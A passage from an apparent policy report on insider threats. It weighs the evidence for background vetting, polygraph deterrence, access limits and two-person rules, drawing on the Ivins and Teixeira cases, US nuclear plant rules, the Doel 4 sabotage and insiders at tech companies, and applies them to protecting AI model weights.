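A third difficulty is that spies share many traits with harmless colleagues. Wood and Wiskoff found that 39 of their 117 spies drank immoderately or used illegal drugs, which they considered consistent with the government's criteria for refusing clearances. They did not compare the spies statistically with the general public, so the figure does not show how much more common such drinking or drug use was among spies. Fischer's *Espionage by the Numbers* reports that 39 percent of people in a later set of 148 cases had foreign relatives, but the relatives played no role in most of the recruitments. Even a real difference would be of limited use to an investigator. If 1 in 1,000 employees were a spy, and a trait were three times as common among spies as among their colleagues, a person with that trait would have about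 a 3 in 1,000 chance of being a spy.

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by recording what investigators found about each person at the start and then following everyone who received access. But betrayal is so rare that the study would have to be enormous. At Taylor and Snow's upper limit of 1 in 100,000, a researcher would have to follow 2 million people to expect 20 cases. For comparison, about 3.2 million people in the United States held clearances in 1993, according to the Moynihan Commission. Twenty cases split between two methods of vetting would be too few to tell a modest improvement from luck. A study of more common misconduct, such as mishandling documents, would be easier, but its results might not apply to espionage, because different people may commit it.

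Weak evidence that vetting is accurate does not show that it has no effect, because the published cases could look much the same whether clearances kept out many people who would have become spies or hardly any. For the same reason, a famous traitor with a clearance does not prove that vetting is worthless, and a company has little basis for writing a figure such as 60 percent into its security plan. Parts of the process are easier to test. For example, an employer could submit applications with forged degrees or invented jobs to its own background-check provider and count how many the provider catches. That would measure how well the provider finds lies, but not how well lies predict theft.

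Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues (2019) later extended PERSEREC's research from espionage to all publicly known cases in which someone intentionally removed Defense Department resources without authorisation. This gives researchers more cases, but still only ones that came to light. The Defense Science Board's *Strengthening Counterintelligence Capabilities Against the "Insider" Threat* (2020) urged the department to adopt risk-rating tools, which combine data about employees to decide who deserves closer attention, and to begin by agreeing on what data the tools should use. Its public summary gave no error rates for them. The report also criticised existing controls, saying that in a significant number of costly cases, insiders had got round the security on classified networks "with relative ease".

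Wood and Wiskoff thought initial screening was needed, especially for young military recruits with money problems, but that long-serving people posed the greater risk. This conclusion doesn't depend on knowing the error rates. Yet the system spent the most on initial screening. Moving some of that money to later checks makes sense if people often decide to spy long after joining and the later checks would detect the change. At the time, PERSEREC's researchers rated the armed services' continuing checks as only moderately effective.

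### Whether screening deters people

A test that cannot identify spies might still deter some of them. The National Research Council thought polygraph screening probably had some value of this kind. It might discourage employees from breaking the rules, lead others to admit violations and keep people who are poor security risks from applying. The council considered this value separately from accuracy because deterrence depends on what people believe about the test. An employee who believes the polygraph detects every lie may follow the rules even if it doesn't work.

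There are many stories of people confessing during polygraph examinations, but the National Research Council found no direct scientific evidence of how useful the examinations were. It also found no evidence that a real polygraph draws out more confessions than an inactive machine that people believe is a polygraph, which psychologists sometimes use when questioning people. If people confess because they believe the machine works, better sensors would not produce more confessions. Agencies also disagreed about what they wanted from the test, so a programme that collected many admissions of minor rule-breaking might count as a success even if it had never exposed a spy. The Defense Department's figure of 290 cases has the same problem because it combines significant responses with substantive information, without stating how important that information was.

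Withdrawn applications are no better as evidence that vetting keeps spies out. Security officials at one agency told the Moynihan Commission that about 10 percent of applicants for a clearance withdrew, often because they could no longer afford to wait for a process that could take a year or more. Those who withdrew might include good engineers as well as spies, and a spy supported by an intelligence service could wait longer than other applicants. The council raised a related worry that people with scarce skills avoid careers in national security because they fear a false accusation. An employer that counts every withdrawal as a threat averted would be including some good candidates it had lost.

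Heuer argues that fear of being caught is one of the main restraints on espionage, together with moral values and loyalty. He says the risk of getting caught is very high, and notes that 26 percent of the Americans arrested for espionage over 20 years were stopped before they compromised any secrets. But that figure leaves out spies who were never arrested, so it cannot show how likely a spy is to be arrested. It also cannot show how much of the fear comes from vetting and how much from the chance that a foreign buyer is really a counterintelligence officer.

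Deterrence that depends on people believing in the test is also fragile. The council expected the effect to be stronger when people were unsure how strict the threshold was, and much weaker if everyone knew that nobody failed. It predicted that evidence against a test would undercut its usefulness in the long run. Its own findings added to that evidence, and the National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002) put the main conclusion where would-be spies could read it. Agents who have rehearsed with a polygraph, as Montes did, have even less reason to fear one, so belief in the test is likely to deter an anxious amateur more than a trained agent.

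An agency that relies on its staff believing the test works has a further problem, because the officials who decide how much other security to keep must know that it often fails. The council pointed out that these officials may be tested too, and it worried more about their overconfidence than about losing the deterrent. If they also believe the test works, they may cut back on the precautions that would stop a spy who had passed it.

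## Bruce Ivins and Jack Teixeira: warning signs in people with access

Bruce Ivins, a US Army anthrax researcher, and Jack Teixeira, an airman who leaked intelligence, both passed government checks despite having left warning signs on record. Individual cases like these can show what investigators could have found, what colleagues noticed later and how much harm the person's access made possible. Neither individual cases nor counts of caught spies can show how many dangerous people vetting turns away.

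### Ivins and the psychiatrist nobody interviewed

In 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States and sickened 17. The Justice Department concluded that Ivins planned and carried out the attacks alone, and closed its investigation in February 2010. No court tested this conclusion. According to CBS News, Ivins died in 2008 of an apparently intentional overdose after learning that prosecutors planned to indict him.

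The scientific evidence does not settle whether Ivins was guilty. emptywheel (2011), a blog critical of the investigation, quotes a National Academies review's finding that the available science alone could not definitively establish where the anthrax came from. The blog also takes the review as evidence that Ivins probably could not have made the anthrax in his laboratory. But the National Research Council, which conducted the review, did not consider fingerprints, handwriting or behavioural evidence, so it could neither clear Ivins nor confirm his guilt.

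Much of what the public knows about Ivins's warning signs comes from the Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel, whose nine members included psychiatrists, a toxicologist and two Red Cross officials. In 2009 a federal judge authorised the panel to study his mental health and look for lessons that might prevent another attack. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), the panel's 285-page report drew on investigators' files and on mental health records obtained under a court order.

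Ivins had also told mental health professionals about "criminal break-ins" he had committed in earlier years, the Arizona Daily Star reports. He named his psychiatrist on his disclosure forms, but the people checking his background never interviewed her or read her records, according to CBS News. The panel concluded that information about his disqualifying behaviour was "readily available in the medical record", as quoted by Good Morning America. Investigators could have found it without a polygraph or an informer by following up with the psychiatrist he had named.

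By his own account, Ivins had serious mental health problems in the months before the attacks. The panel thought military officials should have noticed his problems and acted long before the letters (KUNC, 2011). But it also described him as very good at keeping parts of his life separate. One member, the psychiatrist Ronald Schouten, told reporters that the panel was impressed by Ivins's ability to "wall-off" (The Washington Times, 2011). Colleagues of such a person may have little to report, which makes the unread medical record more important.

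Ivins was the custodian of a large flask of highly purified spores, which investigators said shared certain genetic mutations with the anthrax in the letters. The Washington Times (2008) reported that, according to the FBI, he had spent an inordinate amount of time alone in the laboratory at night. Investigators said he could not adequately explain why he had worked late at night around the time of both mailings.

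### Teixeira and the four warnings

Teixeira's warning signs began at school. In March 2018 his school suspended him after a classmate heard him talk about Molotov cocktails and guns at the school and make racial threats, according to the Justice Department filing *Government's Supplemental Motion in Support of Pretrial Detention* (2023). He said he had been talking about a video game, but other students disagreed. The local police refused him a firearms card that year because of the remarks. His lawyer later replied that the incident "was thoroughly investigated" and that Teixeira returned to school within days, after a psychiatric evaluation, according to Good Morning America.

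Teixeira enlisted in the Air National Guard in September 2019. When he applied again for a firearms card in 2020, he told the police that his position of trust in the government was a reason to trust him with a gun. The government had not yet decided on his clearance.

The background investigation for that clearance found "some negative information", according to the Air Force Inspector General's *Report of Investigation (S9691)* (2023). The public summary does not specify the information, but any investigator who checked with the local police could have learned about the school incident. An adjudicator weighed the whole file and approved Teixeira for access to Top Secret intelligence in June 2021. His unit received the decision without the negative information.

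Teixeira maintained computers at an intelligence unit in Massachusetts, and the account he used for this also let him read the intelligence on a Top Secret network. Prosecutors said that from about February 2022 he opened hundreds of classified documents that had nothing to do with his job. The FBI believes he began posting secrets on Discord, a chat platform, as early as that month. He posted paragraphs of text at first, then around January 2023 began posting photographs of documents. He had taken the documents home because he was afraid of being caught copying them at work.

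His colleagues noticed his interest in intelligence four times.

| Date | What colleagues saw | What the unit did |
|---|---|---|
| July or August 2022 | He was viewing intelligence on Top Secret sites | Someone told his supervisor, but nobody wrote it down |
| 15 September 2022 | He was viewing intelligence again and writing on a sticky note | Told him to shred the note, without checking what it contained or whether he did; recorded the incident in a memo and told him to stop research he did not need |
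| 25 October 2022 | At a briefing, he asked detailed questions and tried to answer others with what seemed to be Top Secret information | Ordered him to stop and wrote a second memo |
| 30 January 2023 | He was viewing intelligence again | Wrote a third memo and gave security officials a heavily reduced account, without the memos |

The Inspector General found that three people deliberately did not report this behaviour to security officials, although they knew they had to. Some in the unit feared that the officials might "overreact". The Inspector General thinks the leak might have ended several months earlier if any of the three had come forward.

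The dates support this. If the unit had cut off Teixeira's access on 15 September 2022, he would have lost it almost seven months before his arrest on 13 April 2023, and before he began posting photographs. But he may already have been posting text for seven months by that September, and a report would have come too late to prevent those posts.

Teixeira pleaded guilty to six counts of wilfully retaining and transmitting defence information, and a court sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

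### Whether better vetting would have worked

Ivins and Teixeira both passed vetting, but two cases aren't enough to prove that vetting fails. A defender of vetting could argue that the government had the warning signs, or could easily have obtained them, and that a better process would have acted on them. That argument needs closer examination because "better vetting" would have meant something different in each case.

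In Ivins's case, the panel wanted employers to examine medical records more thoroughly and the government to require consent to their release before granting a clearance, according to The Washington Times. An investigator with that consent could have read about the break-ins in his medical records. The army could then have kept Ivins away from anthrax because he had admitted to crimes, without having to foresee a murder.

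The panel also said that the attacks themselves "could have been anticipated — and prevented", a much stronger claim than that Ivins should not have had access. It reviewed his life after the Justice Department had named him as the killer, and it studied only him, not other scientists with similar histories. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center, none of the panel's members believes that a profile of a bioterrorist exists. Without such a profile, the panel had little basis for saying that his behaviour pointed to anthrax letters, though it could reasonably call the behaviour disqualifying.

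The argument also depends on Ivins's guilt. The panel described him as psychologically disposed to carry out the mailings, and its report gave the FBI's conclusion some support. The forensic psychiatrist Annette Hanson objected to inferring guilt from a psychological profile, and emptywheel objected to the Justice Department's use of a study of lessons for the future as evidence about the crime. The argument could become circular, with Ivins's history used as proof that he was the killer and the killings used as proof that his history was a reliable warning. If he was innocent, he was a false positive, and stricter vetting would have removed a troubled scientist without preventing the mailings.

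Routine access to medical records could also make them less informative. A scientist who knows that his employer will read his psychiatrist's notes may not mention a break-in, or may not see a psychiatrist at all. The panel could read what Ivins had confided partly because he had expected it to stay private. An employer might do better to ask the psychiatrist a narrow question, such as whether a patient is safe to work with dangerous material, but the answer would still depend on what the patient had been willing to say.

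For Teixeira, better vetting would have meant stricter judgment, because the investigators found negative information and the adjudicator decided that it was not disqualifying. That decision looks bad in hindsight, but in 2021 the file concerned a young man with no known history of mishandling secrets. If it included the school incident, the adjudicator may also have seen that he had passed a psychiatric evaluation and returned to class. Another adjudicator might have refused him, but would then have had to refuse other applicants with similar records.

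The violent comments that prosecutors quote in their motion all date from November 2022 to March 2023, at least sixteen months after Teixeira received his clearance. In them, he talks about killing large numbers of people and about turning a minivan into an "assassination van". They make his history look more alarming, but no investigator could have found them in 2021, although a later check of his social media might have found them.

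The Inspector General saw indications that Teixeira could have been placed under enhanced monitoring, an option between refusing him and trusting him, and that his unit might have acted faster if it had known about the concerns in his file. Enhanced monitoring seems more promising than informing the unit. His supervisors already had three memos about his behaviour at work, and those who withheld them from security officials might have been just as protective of him if they had known about a suspension from school.

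### Harmless people with the same record

An agency can't judge whether a stricter rule would have been worthwhile without knowing how many people with a record like Teixeira's never leak anything. Prosecutors trying to keep him in jail had no reason to count them. Some invented figures show why that number matters even if such a record is a strong warning sign.

Suppose an agency clears 1 million people, and 10 of them will leak secrets on Teixeira's scale. Half of the leakers have a record of threatening remarks at school or something equally worrying, compared with 2 percent of everyone else. Such a record is 25 times as common among leakers. If the agency refuses everyone who has one, it stops 5 leakers and turns away about 20,000 harmless people, many of them for something they said as teenagers. Nearly everyone it refuses is harmless because leakers are so rare, and the polygraph has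 the same problem.

An inquiry after a leak has another advantage over an investigator, because it already knows the outcome when it chooses which details to call warning signs. For Teixeira these were a suspension and a refused firearms card, but for the next leaker they might be debts and a divorce. Suppose an inquiry would regard 20 things as warning signs, and each appears independently in the files of 5 percent of loyal employees. Then 36 percent of loyal employees would have none of them (0.95 to the 20th power), 64 percent would have at least one, and 26 percent would have two or more. In real files, troubles tend to cluster in the same people, so fewer employees would have any signs, but some would have many.

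The objection from hindsight is weaker for Ivins's record. Presumably far fewer scientists have admitted to criminal break-ins than have unpaid debts, and few posts involve anthrax. If 1 percent of the applicants for 100 such posts had a comparable history, the laboratory would lose about one candidate by refusing everyone with that history. It could justify this even if nearly everyone it refused was harmless, because hiring someone dangerous might kill people. An AI company could apply the same reasoning to the few people who control copies of its weights, but a rule this strict would turn away far more harmless candidates if it covered every researcher.

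Hindsight is least of a problem in judging what Teixeira's colleagues saw at work. They did not know that he was posting secrets, according to CBS News's report on the Inspector General's findings, and the first sighting was ambiguous because many bored employees read things they do not need. But by January 2023 he had twice been ordered to stop and had carried on. His supervisors could recognise this as a violation without knowing about the leaks.

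The unit could also have blocked his access to intelligence while security officials examined which documents he had opened, without first deciding whether he was a leaker. If he had turned out to be merely curious, he would have lost access only to material he had no right to see. Such a false alarm does much less harm than refusing someone a career, so a company can act on much weaker evidence when the response is to check a log or suspend a permission.

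The government already had the records that prosecutors later used to reconstruct what Teixeira had opened and searched for. The Air Force also had a central office for combining signs of insider threats from monitoring, personnel files and other sources. But Teixeira's unit never told security officials everything it knew about him, and nobody acted at the time on the mismatch between his reading and his job.

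### Narrower access and a second person

According to the Inspector General, some people in Teixeira's unit believed that anyone with a clearance and an account could read whatever was on the network. In effect, they treated his clearance as a reason both to give him the account and not to ask what he did with it. Commanders made this worse by encouraging computer staff to attend weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered. The briefings made it harder for colleagues to say which intelligence Teixeira should not have been reading.

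The Inspector General pointed out that computer specialists needed access to the system but not to the intelligence on it. If the unit had separated the two, Teixeira could have done his job with far less to leak. The separation would have worked from his first day, whatever the adjudicator thought of his school record, and would have prevented both the text posts and the photographs.

This kind of separation is hard to maintain because people who look after a system can often change its permissions. AI companies have the same problem with the engineers who run their storage servers. A company can encrypt the weights and keep the keys elsewhere, so an engineer can replace a failed disk without being able to read it. The company still has to trust the people who control the keys, but there can be far fewer of them.

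A two-person rule would have helped less against Teixeira, unless it had covered reading as well as printing. He worked night shifts in a crew of three, but crew members could spend hours alone in other parts of the building, and nobody had to approve what they printed. Requiring approval to print would have made it much harder for him to take documents home and photograph them. But he could still have read a report on screen and written it up afterwards, which could have been enough for his earlier posts.

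His colleagues were already witnesses, and several of them spoke up within the unit, but three people decided against getting a co-worker into trouble. An approver has an easier choice than a witness, because the action cannot go ahead without their consent. But the rule would have depended on the same people, who might have approved one another's print jobs without much scrutiny. Members of the unit told inspectors that they trusted co-workers without checking their need to know, and that people often followed one another through secure doors.

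Limiting Ivins to the material his job required would not have kept him from the anthrax, because he was responsible for the flask that held it. But requiring a second qualified person whenever anyone handled the spores would have kept him from working with them alone at night. If he was the killer, he would have had to deceive or recruit that colleague.

However, the rule would have needed to cover every visit, because someone who removes a tiny sample of anthrax can culture more of it. A laboratory that only checked for large missing quantities could overlook the theft. In this respect, spores are more like a research secret than a terabyte of model weights. The army laboratory also had trouble following its existing safety procedures. According to an army report described by The Washington Times, anthrax bacteria had escaped from secure areas of the building into unprotected ones. The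 laboratory might not have enforced a rule requiring company at night either.

A second person in the laboratory would also have been useful if Ivins was innocent. Investigators held his unexplained nights there against him, and a colleague who had been present could have told them what he was doing.

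## How nuclear plants limit people they have already vetted

When Nevo proposed screening AI staff, he cited the rules for nuclear plants as a precedent. Those rules require strict vetting and also strictly limit the people who pass it. *Access Authorization*, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US power reactors, explains that the agency put more emphasis on the trustworthiness of plant workers after the attacks of September 2001. The NRC issued security orders to the plants, and its *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009) turned them into standing rules.

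### What a worker has to pass

The vetting rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*. They cover anyone who enters a plant's protected area without an escort, and anyone who could affect its safety or security electronically, even from elsewhere. The company that runs the plant needs the person's signed consent, and then has to check:

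- identity, including fingerprint results and, for foreign nationals, immigration status;
- work history over the past three years, including what the person did while unemployed;
- credit history and criminal record;
- reputation, through references who are not close relatives and do not live with the person.

Each applicant also takes a standardised psychological test, with thresholds that a psychologist or psychiatrist sets in advance. Anyone whose scores raise concern has a clinical interview, as does everyone applying for a critical job. Critical jobs include reactor operators, armed guards, network administrators, people who search others and people who decide who gets access.

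After that, workers watch one another. They all have to pass an exam on recognising worrying behaviour, refresh the training about once a year and report what they see. Reports go to a reviewing official, who must suspend or end a person's access during the investigation if there is reason to doubt their reliability, even without proof that they are dangerous. The rule could still fail if people don't report, as happened when Teixeira's supervisors ignored their own duty to do so.

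Workers must report their own arrests, and the official who decides on their access has to reconsider it the same day. The rules also require other checks, which are stricter for critical jobs.

| | Most workers | Critical jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal record and credit history | At least every 5 years | At least every 3 years |
| Psychological reassessment | Not routine | At least every 5 years |
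| Supervisor's review | Every year | Every year |

RAND's six-monthly screening does not vary by job in this way. If a worker's checks are overdue, a nuclear plant must withdraw the worker's access until the checks are complete.

A worker who is refused access at one plant also may not enter another, even with an escort, until the second plant has completed its own initial vetting. An engineer rejected by one AI company could apply to another without the second company learning why. Nuclear workers have a right to know the grounds for a refusal and to have an impartial manager review it. Strict vetting therefore does not require secret reasons, although a plant may conceal who supplied the information.

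### What an approved worker still may not do

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors* limits what a maintenance technician can do on an ordinary day, even after the technician has passed all these checks.

At the entrance, guards confirm the technician's identity and authorisation and search for weapons and explosives, even if the technician has twenty years of good service. Police officers on official duty are exempt from the search, and armed guards who step out during a shift can return without a firearms search.

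Inside the plant's gate, the control room, the spent fuel pool, the alarm stations and other vital equipment are in separate vital areas behind a second barrier. Plants must lock these areas and set alarms when nobody is inside. A worker who has passed the gate can enter a vital area without an escort only if a manager has put them on that area's access list, which a manager must reapprove at least every 31 days. NRC's *Insider Mitigation Program* (2022) explains that workers must need the access for their duties, and that a possible future need is not enough.

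The monthly review directly counters privilege creep. If workers' need for a room ends at random times during the month, they keep access about 15 days too long on average. With an annual review, the average would be about six months.

Once inside a vital area, however, the technician may usually work alone. The Code of Federal Regulations requires a two-person rule there, with each worker in sight of the other, only in response to a credible threat. It has a permanent two-person rule for equipment that moves a type of fuel containing plutonium, but according to NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), no plant has ever been subject to that rule.

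The rules are stricter for the alarm system. An operator in one alarm station cannot switch off a sensor or unlock a protected door unless the operator in the other station knows and agrees. The two stations must also be designed so that a single act cannot disable both. RAND's two-person rule for changes to sensitive code would likewise prevent one person at an AI company from making those changes alone.

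Armed guards make random patrols of the accessible areas that contain equipment whose combined loss could cause an accident, and they must be able to recognise signs of tampering. The NRC also wants plant operators to look for tampering, such as misaligned valves and cut wires, during their rounds. These patrols help explain why a plant can let people work alone more than RAND would when they copy weights. If a guard finds a closed valve in time, someone can reopen it, but finding a theft of weights in a log does not undo it.

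Plants also have to let emergency staff in quickly, because a delay could make an accident worse. An insider could exploit this by causing an emergency. AI companies have less reason to allow such exceptions, because they can usually wait a day to copy a model without endangering anyone. RAND wanted no emergency override for its approval rule.

### How regulators count vetting

Every US power reactor must have an insider mitigation programme that combines its programmes for access authorisation, fitness for duty, cyber security and physical protection. Fitness for duty includes random drug and alcohol tests and confidential help for workers with personal problems. The NRC wants counsellors to report anyone who might cause harm, without making workers think that asking for help will count against them. It is hard to achieve both, as Ivins's case suggests.

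The required combination is meant to address both the intent and the capability of a potential insider. But the NRC's guidance does not give vetting a probability of success that a plant could combine with the failure rates of its locks and patrols. The regulation requires "high assurance" that workers are trustworthy, which is a qualitative standard. The commission has decided that "high assurance" means the same as "reasonable assurance", and in June 2026 the NRC proposed using "reasonable assurance" in the rules.

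The NRC requires plants to plan for some dangerous people passing vetting, rather than estimating how many do. Each plant must be able to defeat a defined attack, called the "design basis threat", and it cannot leave insiders out of that threat because all its workers have passed their checks. According to the NRC, separate guidance covers both active and passive insiders. An active insider might disable an alarm, for example, while a passive one might only tell attackers when the guards change shifts. That guidance is not public, so outsiders cannot check how demanding its scenarios are.

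The NRC expects vetting to provide some of a plant's protection. It warns that if a plant lets someone keep unescorted access after questionable behaviour, the burden falls "solely on the physical protection elements". That is a good reason to act on warning signs, but a plant can't use it to work out how far it could safely reduce physical protection if its vetting improved.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020), which the NRC considered when it revised its guidance, distinguishes preventive from protective measures. Preventive measures, such as vetting, keep potential insiders out or reduce their opportunities, while protective measures detect, delay and stop someone who acts. A test of the protective measures can begin with an insider who already has access, so it doesn't require an estimate of how often vetting fails.

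The NRC tests a plant's entire security at once through mock attacks, called force-on-force exercises, which can reveal that guards arrive too late or that a barrier gives way too soon. By contrast, plants have to audit their vetting programme about every two years to confirm that it complies with the rules. An auditor can find a missing reference check, but cannot tell from a complete file whether the check would have identified a saboteur.

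Independent evidence may become scarcer. By 2028 the NRC will stop leading the mock attacks and will instead observe plants running their own, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The article says the NRC is also retiring its separate inspection procedures for access authorisation and fitness for duty, though inspectors will still examine samples of security work, including fitness for duty.

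### What the NRC would trade for what

In June 2026, the NRC proposed dropping the requirement that plants repeat credit checks on workers, though plants would still check credit before granting access. The NRC says experience has shown that repeat credit checks "add little value", and that criminal-record updates and behavioural observation identify concerns more effectively. It gives no figures to support this. Still, the NRC has decades of experience, and AI companies should consider its judgment before they buy frequent credit checks.

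A second change would link vetting to the harm a worker could do. A plant could drop psychological assessments and most of its behavioural observation training if it showed that no attack it has to plan for could release more radiation than a set limit, even if nobody intervened. The NRC originally developed these lighter requirements for some new reactors. By the same reasoning, an AI company could vet researchers less if they used the sealed hardware that RAND recommends, but only after proving that the hardware worked.

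The third change is harder to defend. Plants that joined a government service reporting new arrests could repeat criminal-record checks less often, which makes sense because the service provides much of the same information. But they could also review their lists of who may enter vital areas less often. Arrest reports don't show whether a technician still needs to enter the control room, so this kind of vetting can't replace access minimisation.

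The NRC estimates that the whole package, most of which does not concern vetting, would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) objects that the rules would let plant owners dramatically weaken protection against attacks, and says the clear objective is to save them money. Savings this large give the industry a strong reason to welcome the changes, but they do not show whether any particular check was useful.

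### The sabotage of Doel 4

On 5 August 2014, someone at the Doel 4 reactor in Belgium opened a valve and drained about 65,000 litres of lubricating oil from the steam turbine. The turbine overheated and was severely damaged, and the reactor shut down automatically. The turbine was in the non-nuclear part of the plant, and no radiation escaped. Doel 4 did not restart until December. The estimated cost ranges from about $100 million to $200 million.

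Belgian investigators treated the incident as deliberate and suspected someone with access to the plant, but they never publicly identified the culprit. Nobody can therefore say whether the person took the job to do harm, turned against the company later or acted under threat, or whether a deeper background check would have revealed a warning sign.

The inquiry drew attention to another worker, a contractor who had passed a security check for Doel and left in 2012 to fight in Syria. He was gone well before the sabotage, so he could not have opened the valve himself. His case shows more clearly than the sabotage how an approval can become out of date.

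Electrabel, which ran the plant, responded by adding cameras and barring anyone from entering certain sensitive areas alone. It could do this without knowing who the culprit was, whereas to improve its vetting it would have needed to know what to look for. A second person in the room might have noticed the valve being opened, whatever the first person's motive, unless the two were working together.

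Doel also shows that access limits protect only what planners think to include. The turbine is not on the US list of areas that every plant must treat as vital, although the NRC warns that tampering with equipment outside the most protected groups can hamper the response to an emergency. An AI company could make a similar mistake by guarding its main copy of the weights more closely than a backup or a test server.

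### Bunn and Sagan's warning

In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), the nuclear security scholars Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan advise organisations not to assume that background checks will solve the insider problem. People can change after a check, and reliable people can come under pressure that no check could predict. Bunn and Sagan also discuss Ivins, but a bank robbery better illustrates the risk from such pressure.

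In 2004 a gang took the families of two Northern Bank managers in Belfast hostage and forced the managers to help steal £26.5 million. A background check would not have helped, because the managers were trying to protect their families. The bank required two managers to open the vault together, but the gang coerced both. Relying on a second approver instead of vetting can therefore leave a company exposed to the same threat. A delay before the money could leave, or a limit on how much could leave at once, might have helped even with both managers under threat.

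Defenders of vetting can reply that insiders have rarely caused serious damage at nuclear plants, perhaps partly because of strict checks. This is a fair objection to Bunn and Sagan's evidence, because they collected failures to learn from them and so left out anyone the checks turned away or deterred.

But the plants' good record is a result of the whole security system, as it is with cleared government staff. The plants also search their workers, lock vital areas, patrol at random and build in safety systems that make sabotage harder. It may be that few workers want to cause an accident, especially one that could kill them. The record therefore supports keeping background checks as part of this combination, which Bunn and Sagan do not dispute, but it does not support an AI company adopting the checks without the locks and patrols.

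### Where the comparison with AI fails

Theft of model weights is harder to notice than sabotage of a reactor or theft of nuclear fuel. Sabotage damages equipment, and an inventory can reveal missing fuel, but a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place. The company therefore has to record and restrict copying.

US reactor guards search people on the way in because the main concern is a weapon or a bomb. These searches are a good example of treating everyone alike, but an AI company has to worry mostly about what leaves, so it also has to search people on the way out and check data sent over its network, which never passes a guard.

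Research is also less predictable than running a plant. A plant manager can usually predict which rooms a technician will need next month because the work follows set procedures, but a researcher may need a different model, a new tool or another team's results at short notice. If managers had to approve every such change, they might delay useful experiments or start approving requests without reading them. The monthly list would work much better for the people who store, copy and move weights, because their duties are more stable. RAND's restricted interfaces suit researchers better than a list of rooms.

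## Insiders at KnowBe4, Google and OpenAI

Nuclear plants keep reviewing workers after approving them because a danger can arise long after hiring. How much a hiring check could have helped against a particular insider depends on when the danger arose, and this differs in three cases at technology companies. In 2024 KnowBe4, a computer security training company, hired a North Korean worker who was using someone else's identity. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, began copying the company's AI secrets about three years after he joined. US prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, of hiding a recording device in a conference room about 14 months after he started work. He has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial.

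| | KnowBe4 | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired | 2024 | 2019 | July 2025 |
| First known or alleged misconduct | When the company laptop arrived | May 2022 | September 2026 |
| What a hiring check could have found | A false identity | No known warning sign | Open ties to Saudi Arabia, but no known misconduct |
| Access the job gave | A company laptop, but not yet the corporate network | Confidential files on AI data centres | Internal documents and search tools, but not the conference room |

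### A stolen identity at KnowBe4

KnowBe4 needed a software engineer for its internal AI team. Sjouwerman, who ran the company at the time, writes in *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us* (2024) that it interviewed applicants, ran background checks and verified references. The man it hired also passed four video interviews, according to Security Boulevard's *KnowBe4 Unknowingly Hired Fake North Korean IT Worker* (2024). He was a North Korean operative using the stolen identity of a person in the United States.

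The background check may have worked as intended. It would have confirmed that a real person had an acceptable record, but the applicant was using that person's stolen identity. A deeper search of debts, travel and past employers would have revealed more about the victim and nothing about the man KnowBe4 was hiring.

He began loading malware as soon as he received his company laptop. Security software on the laptop detected it and alerted KnowBe4's security team, who called him to offer help and quickly became suspicious. TechTarget dates the first suspicious activity to 15 July 2024 and reports that KnowBe4 caught him before he reached the corporate network. According to Sjouwerman, the company lost no data.

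This was a success for monitoring, but malware is one of the easier things for such software to detect. An impostor who did the job competently and read whatever documents came his way would have given it much less to detect. KnowBe4 concedes in *North Korean Fake Employees Are Everywhere* that it was lucky in some ways, though it says it had also worked hard to be prepared. In October 2024 Sjouwerman added ten changes he thinks other employers should make to their hiring, so he evidently did not think good monitoring made the hiring check less important.

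Many other companies have made the same mistake. Axios' *North Korean workers infiltrate cyber industry* (2024) describes a long-running scheme in which North Koreans take remote jobs to earn money for their government and collect company secrets, often using AI to disguise themselves on calls. According to ITPro's *North Korean IT workers*, the US attorney's office for the District of Columbia has linked such scams to more than 300 companies and a cost of $17 million. That averages less than $57,000 per company, which is closer to several months of an engineer's pay than to the value of a stolen AI model. However, a few companies may have lost much more, and the count leaves out those that never discovered their impostor. KnowBe4 thinks thousands of organisations are probably hiring such workers, but it sells security training and so has an interest in a high estimate.

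US sanctions bar companies from hiring people in North Korea. An employer can therefore break the law by paying an impostor who does honest work and never accesses secrets. This is a good reason to verify identity even where there is little worth stealing.

### Why identity is easier to check than loyalty

An employer can verify an applicant's identity before making an offer. It is harder to predict whether an honest applicant will steal something three years later, because that may depend on a job offer they receive after they are hired.

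Identity checks also produce false positives, because honest people change their names, lose documents and have errors in their records. In a hypothetical case, 10 of 10,000 job applicants are impostors, and a first check flags 90 percent of the impostors and 1 percent of everyone else.

- Impostors flagged: 90% of 10 = 9.
- Honest applicants flagged: 1% of 9,990 = about 100.
- Share of flagged applicants who are impostors: 9 ÷ 109 = about 8%.

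More than nine in ten of the flagged applicants are honest, so the low base rate causes the same problem as it did with the polygraph. But the company can resolve these 109 cases within days by asking each applicant to bring original documents to an office and repeat part of the technical interview there. The honest applicants can do this and start work perhaps a week late. An impostor living abroad would have to send a stand-in who could also pass the interview. The National Research Council knew of no such follow-up test for spies.

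A company can also test its identity checks with false papers and its records checks with forged degrees, but it has no comparable way to test its predictions of who will stay loyal.

An identity check therefore deserves more credit than a prediction of loyalty, but only for stopping impostors. It does not stop people who apply under their own names, as Ding and Alfozan did. Mint quotes Aviv Nahum, whose start-up sells software for detecting insider risk, as objecting that verifying people's identity and then trusting whatever they do can miss a threat that develops over time. He has a product to sell, but his objection fits the Google case well.

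### Linwei Ding's year of copying at Google

Ding moved to the United States in 2010 to study for a master's degree and worked for several Silicon Valley companies before Google hired him in 2019, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. His job gave him access to confidential information about the hardware and software of Google's supercomputing data centres. The main dates in the prosecution's account are these:

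| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Ding begins uploading confidential files to a personal account |
| Around June 2022 | He discusses becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company |
| Late 2022 | He visits the company, Rongshu, in China and starts to join investor meetings |
| 2 May 2023 | The uploads end |
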